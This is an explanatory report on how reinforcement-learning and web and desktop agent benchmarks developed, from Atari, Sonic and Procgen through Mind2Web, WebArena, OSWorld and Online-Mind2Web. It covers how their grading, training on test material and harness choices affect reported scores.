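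Later agents did much better in some games. With handwritten information about rooms and keys, Go-Explore averaged 1.7 million points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, above the human record of 1.2 million. The tests used sticky actions and a time limit of just under two hours.

### No unseen levels

All these scores came from games on which the agents had already practised. Nichol and colleagues complained that RL research tended to "train on the test set". Bellemare and colleagues chose their methods' settings without using their fifty test games, but they still trained each agent on the same game they tested it on.

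OpenAI's 2018 *Sonic* benchmark used 47 levels for training and held back 11 for testing, mostly with familiar objects and scenery in new layouts. An agent's score was its average over a million steps of practice on each test level. Training on the 47 levels first roughly doubled PPO's score, to 3,128. But Rainbow scored 2,749 without any prior training, so the best result with transfer was only 14% higher than the best without it. People averaged 7,438.

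After practicing on the test levels, the pretrained PPO agent scored 3,926, well below the 5,084 it had reached on the training levels. Its performance on the test levels before any practice on them hardly improved after the first few million steps of training. Hundreds of millions more steps kept improving its play on the training levels but didn't make it much better at *Sonic* in general. The test levels may have been harder, though, and 47 training levels may have been too few.

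In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) dealt with both problems by having a program generate the levels. In their game, CoinRun, a character starts on the left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin on the right. They could make as many levels as they wanted and draw the training and test levels from the same distribution. They trained every agent for 256 million steps but varied the number of training levels, and allowed no practice on the test levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents completed using either the small neural network from DQN or a deeper one.

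| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Researchers who looked only at the training levels would have chosen the small-network agent trained on 100 levels. It was the best of the small-network agents on familiar levels but the worst on new ones. Even its 66.8% on new levels is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that couldn't see the screen earned about half of the maximum reward in a later and somewhat harder version of CoinRun.

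The training scores would also have hidden the value of the deeper network. With 500 training levels, the two networks differed by just over one percentage point on those levels but by almost ten on unseen ones. A benchmark without unseen levels gives researchers little reason to develop methods that generalise.

Random actions during training also improved CoinRun agents' performance on unseen levels, by more than several standard techniques for reducing overfitting. But Cobbe and colleagues cite experiments with generated mazes in which agents often memorised levels despite sticky actions. An agent that watches the screen can still rely on memory, by recognising a familiar scene and recalling what worked there. Detecting this kind of memorisation requires new scenes, because sticky actions only expose agents that replay moves without responding to the screen.

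OpenAI extended the idea to 16 games in Procgen, described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020). When the training set was small, agents did much better on familiar levels than on new ones in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. The researchers recommended training on 500 levels and testing on new ones, because running the full experiment regularly would take too much compute.

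One experiment by Cobbe and colleagues imitated Atari's fixed order of levels. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved on to the next only when it succeeded. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing of general use. This is the closest evidence for what may have happened in Atari games, but it comes from different games. Some Atari games, such as *Pong*, also have no series of levels to memorise.

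DQN's network, which researchers often used for Atari, was big enough for that fixed set of games but too small for Procgen, where the levels keep changing. It almost completely failed to learn when Cobbe and colleagues trained it on the full variety of Procgen levels, while larger networks made good progress.

Like the *Sonic* benchmark, CoinRun and Procgen tested agents only on new levels of games they had trained on. If an agent needs thousands of levels to learn to play one simple game reliably, its scores on 50 games are very weak evidence of how it would play a new one.

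### What the Atari collection achieved

ALE was more successful as a test of learning algorithms than as a test of agents. DQN learned dozens of games from the screen with the same network and settings, which was good evidence that it was the kind of general learning method Bellemare and colleagues had wanted. Atari games then became the most common environments for testing RL algorithms, according to *OCAtari* (2023). They gave researchers a shared set of problems, including late rewards in *Skiing* and sparse ones in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

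Once researchers agreed on the rules, they could also use the games to correct mistaken impressions. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with an older kind of algorithm that used hand-designed descriptions of the screen. Across 60 games with sticky actions, each did better than the other in the same number of games. DQN's advantage was that it learned its own description of the screen, and its scores alone would not have justified the attention it received.

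Some of the resulting algorithms worked outside Atari. Ecoffet and colleagues used Go-Explore to train a simulated robot arm to put an object on a chosen shelf, with a reward only for success. The arm succeeded in 99% of trials, whereas PPO earned no reward in a billion frames. Cobbe and colleagues tuned a version of PPO for Procgen and found that it also achieved competitive scores on Atari. Both groups reused the algorithm but trained new agents from scratch.

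## How did web-agent benchmarks develop after World of Bits?

World of Bits offered small working pages that nobody uses in daily life (MiniWoB) and recordings of real websites (FormWoB and QAWoB), so researchers had to choose between working pages and realistic ones. From 2022, they built a series of benchmarks that dealt with this problem in different ways. They used most of these to test language models already trained on text, whereas they had used the early testbeds mainly to train agents that started with no knowledge.

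### A simulated shop and recorded websites

*WebShop* (2022) presents a simulated online shop in which an agent reads a request for a product and has to buy something that matches it. If the request is for a blue cotton shirt under $30, a program can automatically compare the purchase with those requirements and compute a reward. The researchers wanted agents to learn from this feedback, and they trained agents in the shop, as Shi and colleagues had done in World of Bits. WebShop used more realistic language than MiniWoB, but it covered only one site and tested only buying, not other tasks such as returning a product.

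Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) prioritized variety in *Mind2Web*, collecting more than 2,000 tasks from 137 real websites in 31 domains and recording the actions that crowdworkers took to complete them. They wanted an agent that could follow instructions on any website, so Mind2Web has separate tests for unfamiliar tasks, websites and domains. The HTML of real pages was often too long for a large language model to read, and they got better results when a smaller model first picked out the relevant parts.

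Mind2Web is a set of recordings of crowdworkers using websites, so the agent doesn't interact with running sites. At each step, the agent sees the page the crowdworker saw and predicts an operation, such as clicking or typing, and the page element to use. The grader compares this prediction with what the crowdworker did. The agent then moves to the next recorded page, even if its prediction didn't match.

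### The trouble with scoring each step

Step-by-step scoring counts only one way of doing a task as correct. Suppose a customer wants to know when she last bought shampoo. The crowdworker who recorded the task opened the account menu and then the list of past orders, but the agent types "shampoo" into a search box on the same page. Even if both routes lead to the answer, the grader marks the agent's first action wrong because it doesn't match the recording.

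Even an agent that takes the recorded route can lose points. A button on a web page often contains a separate element for its label, and clicking either one does the same thing. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which describes a web agent trained on recordings of people's work, reports that Mind2Web's scoring counted choosing the inner element as a mistake. In one of their two tests, the researchers avoided this by replacing the agent's choice with a candidate element that contained it.

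These small mismatches matter a lot when a task counts as complete only if the agent matches every step. If an agent never made a mistake but had a 10% chance at each step of choosing an equally good action that differed from the recording, it would match every step of a seven-step task only 48% of the time.

Step scoring can also overstate an agent's ability. The agent returns to the recorded route after every mistake, so it never has to notice that it is on the wrong page and find its way back. An agent could get most steps right and still finish few tasks on a working website. But the method let Deng and colleagues cover 137 sites without rebuilding any of them, and it shows where in a task an agent goes wrong.

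### One WebArena task, from instruction to verdict

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) wanted websites that were realistic, fully working and the same for everyone, so they built their own from open-source software and filled them with data sampled from real sites. The main sites are an online shop, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, a copy of the software-development site GitLab and a system for managing a store. The researchers chose these four categories after going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. Agents can also use a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of the English Wikipedia.

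They wrote 241 task templates and filled in the blanks in different ways to make 812 tasks. One of the tasks is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". An attempt goes like this:

1. The researchers start the websites from Docker containers, which return them to a fixed initial state. The agent uses an account with its own permissions and history.
2. The agent receives the instruction, the address of the current page, the open tabs and the page's content. Researchers can supply the content as a screenshot, as the DOM or as an accessibility tree, a shorter version of the DOM that gives each useful element's role, text and properties. Zhou and colleagues' own agents read the tree, in which every element has a number, such as "[1582] Add to Cart".
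3. The agent chooses one of 12 types of action. It can click, type or scroll, switch between tabs, go back to the previous page or enter a new address. To press the button above, it writes "click [1582]".
4. The website responds, and the agent sees the new page. This repeats until the agent stops or runs out of steps.
5. The grader looks up the address of the latest post and checks that it contains "/f/nyc", the forum for New York. It then opens the post and checks that the text includes "a car in NYC".

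The agent may reach the forum through a menu, a search or its URL, and it may open the wrong page and go back. The grader checks only whether the right post exists at the end.

If a task asks for information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. An agent asked which customer has the most cancellations must answer exactly "Samantha Jones". An agent asked for a customer's name and email address must give both but can use any wording. If the task is to compare walking and driving times, GPT-4 judges whether the answer means the same as the reference, so "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" both count.

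If a task changes information on a website, the grader can query the site's database or read the affected page. In one of the harder tasks, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map and write it to a file on GitLab, which the grader then reads.

Grading the outcome is a better test of whether an agent did the job than comparing its actions with a recording, but the checks can be wrong. The check above would accept a post advising nobody to keep "a car in NYC" and reject a question about "a car in New York". Outcome grading also takes more work, because someone has to write a check for every task.

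Zhou and colleagues compared their benchmark, WebArena, with earlier ones. They judged that MiniWoB++ and WebShop let agents interact freely and graded results properly, but lacked realistic sites and varied tasks. FormWoB, QAWoB and Mind2Web, in their view, had realistic sites and varied tasks but lacked free interaction and proper grading. They credited WebArena with all four qualities. Their comparison left out the number of websites, and Mind2Web had far more than WebArena. WebArena also had no equivalent of Mind2Web's test on unfamiliar sites.

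### The first WebArena scores

The best agent in the original experiments used GPT-4 and completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. The human participants were five computer-science graduate students, who attempted one task from each of 170 templates and took 110 seconds on average. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving some of the work undone. A careful person could therefore probably do better, so an agent that reaches 78% has not necessarily matched the best that people can do.

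Removing one instruction raised GPT-4's score by almost a quarter, from 11.70% to 14.41%. Zhou and colleagues had included some impossible tasks, such as finding a shop's telephone number when the site doesn't give one, and had first told the agent to stop if a task seemed impossible. GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done. Its score rose when the instruction was removed, even though it now recognised only 44% of the impossible tasks instead of 78%.

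The published percentages imply that about 36 of the 812 tasks were impossible. An agent that declared every task impossible without looking at any pages would have scored about 4.4%. The weakest model in the experiments, Google's TEXT-BISON-001, scored only slightly higher, at 5.05%.

GPT-4 also struggled to repeat its successes on similar tasks. It completed every version of the task in only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined. Some versions were harder than others. For example, copying one named project on GitLab takes a few clicks, but copying all of Facebook's projects means repeating those steps for each one.

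### Pictures, office software and a common interface

The agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiments read pages as text, so they did not need to interpret images. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how VisualWebArena extended WebArena with tasks that require an agent to interpret the images on a page. The agent receives a screenshot along with the accessibility tree and has to connect the two. For instance, if a shopper wants the chair in a photograph, the agent must recognise the chair and then find the element to click.

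*WorkArena* (2024) runs its tasks on the actual cloud product of ServiceNow, a company that sells software for managing office work, whereas WebArena's sites were open-source stand-ins for commercial ones. Researchers can get their own copy for free through ServiceNow's developer program, so they can use a large commercial system without having to imitate it. However, all the tasks use one company's product, and that company controls the service on which they run.

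Each new benchmark also came with its own software, so researchers had to adapt an agent to each one they tested it on. OpenAI had faced the same problem in 2016 and built Gym. WorkArena's developers used Gym's interface for BrowserGym, a general environment that controls a Chromium browser. By December 2024, agents could use many web benchmarks through BrowserGym's single interface, from MiniWoB to WebArena and WorkArena. A companion package, AgentLab, runs the experiments and records what the agents did.

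*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* used the two packages to compare models on six benchmarks through a common interface, but its results table is still easy to misread. To save money, the researchers didn't run the weakest models on the hardest level of WorkArena, and the table shows these missing tests as a grey 0.0. Anyone who copied the numbers without reading the caption would report that the models had failed.

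### Whole desktops

Much computer work happens outside the browser. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out that agents in web benchmarks usually couldn't right-click or hold down the Ctrl key to select several items. Their benchmark has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, involving ordinary programs such as Chrome, the email program Thunderbird, the image editor GIMP and the LibreOffice spreadsheet. Some tasks involve several programs.

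The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can restore to a saved state. It sees a screenshot, and an accessibility tree if the researchers provide one, and sends mouse and keyboard commands written in short pieces of Python. It can also wait, declare the task finished, or declare it impossible. Many tasks begin with documents open and work half done, because people often want help in the middle of a job.

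OSWorld was close to OpenAI's original idea for Universe, in which agents would use any program through a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Universe could reward an agent only in games whose scores it could read. A spreadsheet has no score, so someone had to decide what counted as success and write a program to check it. Nine of OSWorld's researchers did this by hand for all 369 tasks, using 134 checking functions. If the task is to remove Amazon's cookies from the browser, for example, the grader retrieves the cookie data from the virtual machine and checks whether any of Amazon's cookies remain. For some checks, the researchers had to work out how a program stored its files, and they used reverse-engineering tools to decrypt account information in Thunderbird.

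OSWorld's desktop environment was harder to keep fixed than WebArena's websites. Some of its tasks require information that changes, such as a researcher's citation count. The grader fetches the current value at the end of the attempt and compares it with the agent's result, so a correct answer isn't marked wrong for differing from an older value. But the task still depends on an outside website.

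In the first tests, models completed between 0.99% and 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people. On tasks that involved several programs, the best score was 6.57%. The agents often clicked in the wrong place, repeated the same action or made mistakes when an unexpected window appeared. They also had at most 15 steps per task, so an agent that worked sensibly but slowly would have failed some of the longer tasks.

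### How high are scores in late 2026?

In late November 2026, Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, listed 74.3% as the best WebArena score. Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks* lists a slightly higher score from May. For OSWorld, the best results are on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official OSWorld-Verified results as of August. The table compares these results with the original scores.

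| Benchmark | Model and harness | Date | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4, with two examples in the prompt | July 2023 | 14.4% |
| WebArena | OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | 58.1% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek v3.2 in the WebTactix harness | February 2026 | 74.3% |
| WebArena | cotomi Act (+TTS) | May 2026 | 75.7% |
| OSWorld | Best of the original agents | April 2024 | 12.2% |
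| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5, up to 100 steps | August 2026 | 86.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | August 2026 | 90.2% |

The best WebArena agents now score close to the human score of 78%, and the best OSWorld agents score well above the original human score of 72%. Small differences between top scores mean little. For example, WebTactix completed 594 WebArena tasks, but its score of 74.3% excludes 13 of the 812 tasks. Counting those 13 as failures would lower the score to 73.2%.

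The WebArena results probably understate what current models can do. The three best systems in Steel.dev's list used DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, all of which now have successors. The list also contains much smaller models. In October 2026, Nvidia reported 50.9% for a compressed open-weight model of about 24 gigabytes, more than three times GPT-4's original score.

Better models account for only part of the improvement, because the harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and carries out its actions, has changed too. In April 2026, a harness called WebUncertainty reached 46.9% with a version of GPT-4 Turbo that was already two years old. Zhou and colleagues' 14.4% came from a different model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that their simple harness left much of such models' ability unused. A WebArena score therefore measures a model and its harness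 together, so ranking systems by score doesn't reliably rank their models.

Short office tasks are now easy for the best models. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The firm had meant to publish the tasks as a benchmark, but found no fair way to make them hard enough to separate the best models' browser skills. Agents with code tools instead of a browser scored about two points higher at a half to a third of the cost. Working through a screen is therefore often an unnecessary handicap for an agent, although it's still useful for software that agents can't operate any other way.

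### Longer tasks and partial credit

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators. They argued that high scores on such short tasks overstated progress, and built 108 tasks that take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and asking the user about an inconsistency. A new email changes what the agent needs to do partway through the task.

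The benchmark brings back some of the real-time problems that made Universe so difficult. In some tasks, the screen changes between when the agent sees it and when the agent acts. This time, however, the researchers host 31 of the websites themselves and can control the changes.

With tasks this long, a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that misses only the last check. The benchmark therefore divides each task into checkpoints, about 27 on average, and reports both the partial score and the share of tasks that the agent fully completed. The checkpoints test only the final state, in no fixed order. This keeps some of the detail of step scoring without penalizing an agent for choosing its own route.

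In June 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. By late November, Steel.dev listed these higher results, though none for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Model and test conditions | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, tested by Anthropic with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |
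| GPT-6 Astra, tested by OpenAI on the offline tasks | 72.6% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5, tested by Snorkel AI with batched tool calls | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, tested by Meta in its own harness | 66.9% | 32.0% |

The companies used different tasks, graders and harnesses, so the table can't show which model is best. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, was the only one of the four not testing its own model. Differences in speed also complicate the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

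The two columns measure different things, and someone who wants an expense claim filed cares about the second. If an agent passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 77.9%, it would pass all 27 checkpoints of a typical task only about once in 850 attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks, so its failures must have been concentrated in some of them.

XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that the agents they tested could generally handle buttons, menus and code. But over a long task, the agents forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

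*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) moved further back towards judging the process. It divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether an agent has reached each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The two scores measure different things, so the difference doesn't by itself show that OSWorld's graders passed bad work. The subgoals are meant to help developers find out whether an agent clicks in the wrong place or makes typing mistakes, because the remedies differ.

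Subgoals are less restrictive than Mind2Web's recorded actions, because an agent can reach a subgoal in several ways. But Dong describes the subgoals as "sequentially dependent", and an agent that takes a different route to the final goal might skip some of them. Whoever writes the subgoals still has to decide which parts of the route are necessary.

### From testing back to training

WebArena (Zhou et al.) tested existing language models without training them, giving them only an instruction and two examples. OSWorld (Xie et al.) did much the same. Sparse rewards had made it hard for the first web agents to learn, but they were no obstacle here because the models didn't need to learn from them. A success rate of 14% is enough to compare one model with another.

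The features that make these benchmarks good tests also make them useful for reinforcement learning. Researchers can restore the same starting state thousands of times, and a program scores each attempt. Zhou and colleagues gave WebArena a Gym interface, and Xie and colleagues built OSWorld to support learning as well as evaluation. Training in such environments became practical once pretrained models could complete some tasks unaided, because reinforcement learning then had successes to reinforce.

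AI companies now train agents this way. Steel.dev says the model behind the original Operator combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning, a method OpenAI also used for ChatGPT agent. Companies also build replicas of websites, where researchers can inspect every change in a site's state, use those changes to define rewards, collect training data and evaluate agents. OpenAI had also wanted to use Universe for both training and evaluation, but agents in the new environments can already read the page when they start.

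The return of training makes the scores harder to interpret. WebArena and OSWorld are public, and XLANG Lab and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0's tasks, websites and records of agents' attempts. Publication lets other researchers find mistakes and repeat the tests, but it also lets developers train on the material or build training environments that closely resemble it.

Holding back some tasks for testing isn't enough if the training tasks are nearly identical. Suppose a WebArena template produced four tasks, and a developer randomly assigns each one to training or testing with equal probability. For any test task, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set, which means the agent has practised the same request with a different name or product. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep all the tasks from a template in the same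 set.

Even with new templates, the agent may already know the websites. An agent that has practised on WebArena's copy of GitLab knows where the menus are. This knowledge is useful to anyone who uses GitLab, and learning it isn't cheating. But a high score would then show that the agent can use a familiar site, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it could manage an unfamiliar one. Developers can also give agents such knowledge directly. Wizwand labels some WebArena results "Hints=site" and others "Hints=fmt", apparently to separate agents that received advice about the websites from those that received advice only about the answer format.

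Atari researchers also tested agents on familiar games, but they could at least describe exactly what practice an agent had received, because all of its training took place within the experiment. A modern agent's pretraining data may have included descriptions of a benchmark, its RL training may have used similar websites, and its harness may have given it hints. Unless the developer publishes all three, an outside researcher can't tell from a WebArena score how much of the test was new to the agent.

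## How well do test websites stand in for the real web?

The websites in WebArena always load, keep the same layout and never require visitors to prove they are human. Real websites change their prices and menus, show pop-ups, require logins, block suspected bots and sometimes break. An agent that does well on the copies may therefore do worse on the real web. Researchers can test agents on live sites instead, but they can't reset those sites between attempts, and any hotel room an agent books during a test is a real booking.

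### Recorded, copied, generated and live sites

Researchers can record real websites, host working copies, generate new applications or send the agent to live sites.

Recordings of websites go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks less than two years after the benchmark's release and found that 47% were no longer possible or no longer matched the recorded route. Recordings make scores repeatable, but those scores increasingly measure how well an agent would use the websites of 2023.

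Live sites stay current, but the results depend on where and when researchers run the test. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that nine of the websites in Online-Mind2Web, a live benchmark, blocked their network. Bot checks became more common as they sent more requests, so they ran only one attempt at a time on each site and waited two minutes between attempts.

In Microsoft's *Echoverse* (2026), a project that generates applications for training agents, the same small model completed 29.5% of Online-Mind2Web tasks through an ordinary browser and 40.5% through a hosted browser that avoids many of the blocks. The gap suggests that blocking, like network lag in Universe, can make an agent fail at tasks it is able to do.

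Live tests also leave out much of the work people would want agents to do. Email, banking and health records are behind logins, and every attempt would change a real account. Live benchmarks therefore mostly test whether agents can find information on public sites.

| Type of site | Repeatability | Coverage | Safety | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded (Mind2Web, FormWoB) | High | Many sites, but only the recorded routes | No effect on the real site | Recording people doing each task |
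| Self-hosted copy (WebArena) | High, because researchers can restore the starting state | A few fully working sites | Actions stay inside the copy | Building and filling each site |
| Generated application (Echoverse) | High, for the same reason | Twelve applications so far, including imitations of banking and health systems | Actions stay inside the application | Finding and repairing faults |
| Live (Online-Mind2Web) | Low | Any public site that lets the agent in | Actions can affect real accounts and people | Replacing outdated tasks, and grading |

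Grading a live test can cost more than running it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists model costs of $171 to $1,610 for one run through Online-Mind2Web. In October 2026, the leaderboard's maintainers reported on its *Online Mind2Web* page that a counting error had doubled some reported costs, so some of those figures may be too high. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* prices human grading of all 300 attempts at $3,500.

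### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web because they distrusted the high scores developers were reporting. By early 2025, some agents had reached nearly 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. To see how hard the tasks were, Xue and colleagues wrote an agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without using the website any further. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 tasks, so about half of the sampled tasks could be done without navigating a website.

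Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Xue and colleagues kept 167 tasks from Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, took 34 from an earlier live version and wrote 75 new ones. They left out ambiguous tasks, tasks that were no longer possible, and websites with strong bot protection, so agents face fewer obstacles than they would on the open web. A person needs at most 5 steps for the 83 easy tasks, 6 to 10 for the 143 medium ones and at least 11 for the 74 hard ones. The search agent completed 22% of a sample of these tasks.

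The researchers tested six agents, starting each on the website named in the task and telling it not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled any disagreement. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, and the best of those was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

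The companies behind the agents Operator and Browser Use had both reported scores close to 90% on WebVoyager. On the new test, Operator scored more than 25 points lower, and Browser Use scored about 60 points lower, at 30.0%. WebVoyager also used live websites, so these drops don't measure the difference between artificial websites and the real web. The new test had harder and more varied tasks, ruled out the search shortcut and used human graders. Browser Use's earlier score came from an automatic grader that Xue and colleagues found unreliable.

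Operator had scored 58.1% on WebArena's self-hosted copies of websites, about three points below its result on Online-Mind2Web. For this one agent, the copies predicted the result on the new live test better than the old live test did.

### Has the gap closed?

The best reported scores on Online-Mind2Web are as high as the old WebVoyager scores. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that the model scored 92.8% using only screenshots. *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, by Browser Use co-founder Magnus Müller, later reported 97% for the company's agent. Müller attributed the few remaining failures to ambiguous instructions and to websites that were unavailable or had changed.

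These companies didn't grade their agents the way Xue and colleagues did. Müller used his own automatic judge because the original one uses only screenshots and counts data that an agent extracts with code as invented. He also points out that OpenAI has not published its judge or its results on individual tasks. Ohio State University's NLP Group, which runs the official leaderboard, lists human-graded and automatically graded results separately.

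Grading probably doesn't explain the whole rise. One version of the automatic judge from Xue and colleagues overstated Operator's score by 10.5 points. If GPT-5.4's score were overstated by the same amount, its true score would still be above 80%, about 20 points higher than Operator's.

Other agents still do much worse. The best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was 42.3%, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness. *EVIDENT* (2026) reports that agents completed 43.1% of 45 randomly chosen tasks, but only 34.8% when they also had to see the necessary evidence and claim nothing beyond it. One of Pham-Dinh and colleagues' small agents completed 25.7% of the full set. The best commercial systems have closed the gap, according to their developers' own tests, but web agents in general have not.

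GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, 25 points below its score on live websites. Live sites are therefore not always harder for agents than test sites. The choice of tasks and the strictness of the grader can affect scores more than whether the website is real.

### Adding faults to a website

Researchers can measure the effect of an unreliable website by adding faults to a working test. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) puts a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent and the website. Without changing the website, the proxy can delay a page or replace it with an error message, faults that a person would usually handle by refreshing the page and carrying on.

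The researchers tested agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They then repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | No faults | Network errors | Network errors, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL, replicas of well-known websites | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
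| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

On WebVoyager, a short instruction on handling network errors restored almost all of the agent's lost performance. The model could already handle these errors, but its harness lacked the instruction. The same instruction didn't help on REAL. A large drop in a test like this may therefore come from an easily fixed fault in the harness or from a weakness that is harder to fix.

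Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied more than reliability in *StressWeb*. They generated ten websites with 149 tasks and made one clean and six altered versions of each site. The table shows the percentage of checkpoints, or intermediate goals, that agents passed.

| Version of the site | Average of eight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54% | 55.5% |
| Hidden or misleading elements in the page's code | 50% | 49.6% |
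| Some actions fail at random | 46% | 45.5% |
| Text and buttons resized, rotated or moved | 46% | 49.1% |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 39.8% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 31% | 29.0% |
| Some buttons need a double click, without a notice | 26% | 23.4% |

Computer-science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every version. On the clean sites they took 7 steps on average, while GPT-5.2 took 66. So most of the difference between the models and people existed before the researchers disturbed the sites.

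The sizes of these drops in performance don't predict how well agents would do on real websites. In the version with failing actions, 35% of actions had no effect, and few real websites fail that often. The unannounced double click lowered performance the most, but it is rare on the web. To forecast performance from these results, researchers would need to know how often agents meet each problem in practice.

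### How Echoverse generates applications

A generated application can imitate the systems that live tests have to avoid. Microsoft built ten full applications, including an email service, a bank and a health-records system, and two smaller worlds that each practise one skill. Its method works roughly as follows:

1. A program expands a few example scenarios into a specification, and turns the specification into statements that software can check, such as what a page should do.
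2. It generates the application, with a database, a server and a web interface.
3. It tests every statement against the running application and repairs the code until all of them hold.
4. It writes tasks about items that exist in the database. An agent then tries them through the browser, which exposes tasks that the interface makes impossible.
5. A grader checks answers against the database, or compares the database before and after the attempt. An agent that says it closed a support ticket fails unless the ticket's record changed.

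These checks didn't catch everything. In the imitation of a holiday-rental site, a broken guest-count control kept correct bookings from registering. Fixing it raised an agent's completion rate on those bookings from 48% to 78%. On a discussion forum, interface repairs and faster loading raised the number of successes on one group of 37 tasks from 0 to 36. If Microsoft had used the first versions as benchmarks, it would have counted the applications' faults as the agents' failures.

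Microsoft trained a 9-billion-parameter model on GPT-5.4's successful attempts, then tested the model in Microsoft's own applications and on live websites.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own applications | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| WebVoyager, ordinary browser | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| WebVoyager, hosted browser | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web, ordinary browser | 29.5% | 37.2% |
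| Online-Mind2Web, hosted browser | 40.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved on every live test, so some of what it learned carried over. But it gained 31 points in Microsoft's own applications and only 3 to 8 on live sites. Microsoft offers a plausible explanation. Its applications involve logins and changes to stored data, while the live tests mostly involve reading public pages. Live tests may therefore not measure some of what the model learned.

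Training on more examples from the same applications eventually stopped helping the model elsewhere. When Microsoft increased the number of examples from 6,400 to 20,000, the model kept improving in the generated applications, but its score on Online-Mind2Web fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding more kinds of application worked better.

Microsoft also compared shallow applications with deeper ones, in which an early choice affected what the agent could do later. Training on shallow applications lowered the score on the live recipe site Allrecipes from 80% to 75%, while training on deep ones raised it to 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the shallow applications made no difference and the deep ones raised the score from 48% to 65%. The Hugging Face test had only 37 tasks, so that gain is about six tasks. WebVoyager averages about 43 tasks per site, so a 5-point change on Allrecipes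 is probably about two tasks.

### Simulated customers

For some agents, the environment includes people. A customer-service agent has to find out what the customer wants, and customers leave out details, misunderstand questions and get annoyed. Hiring people for every test would be slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the customer.

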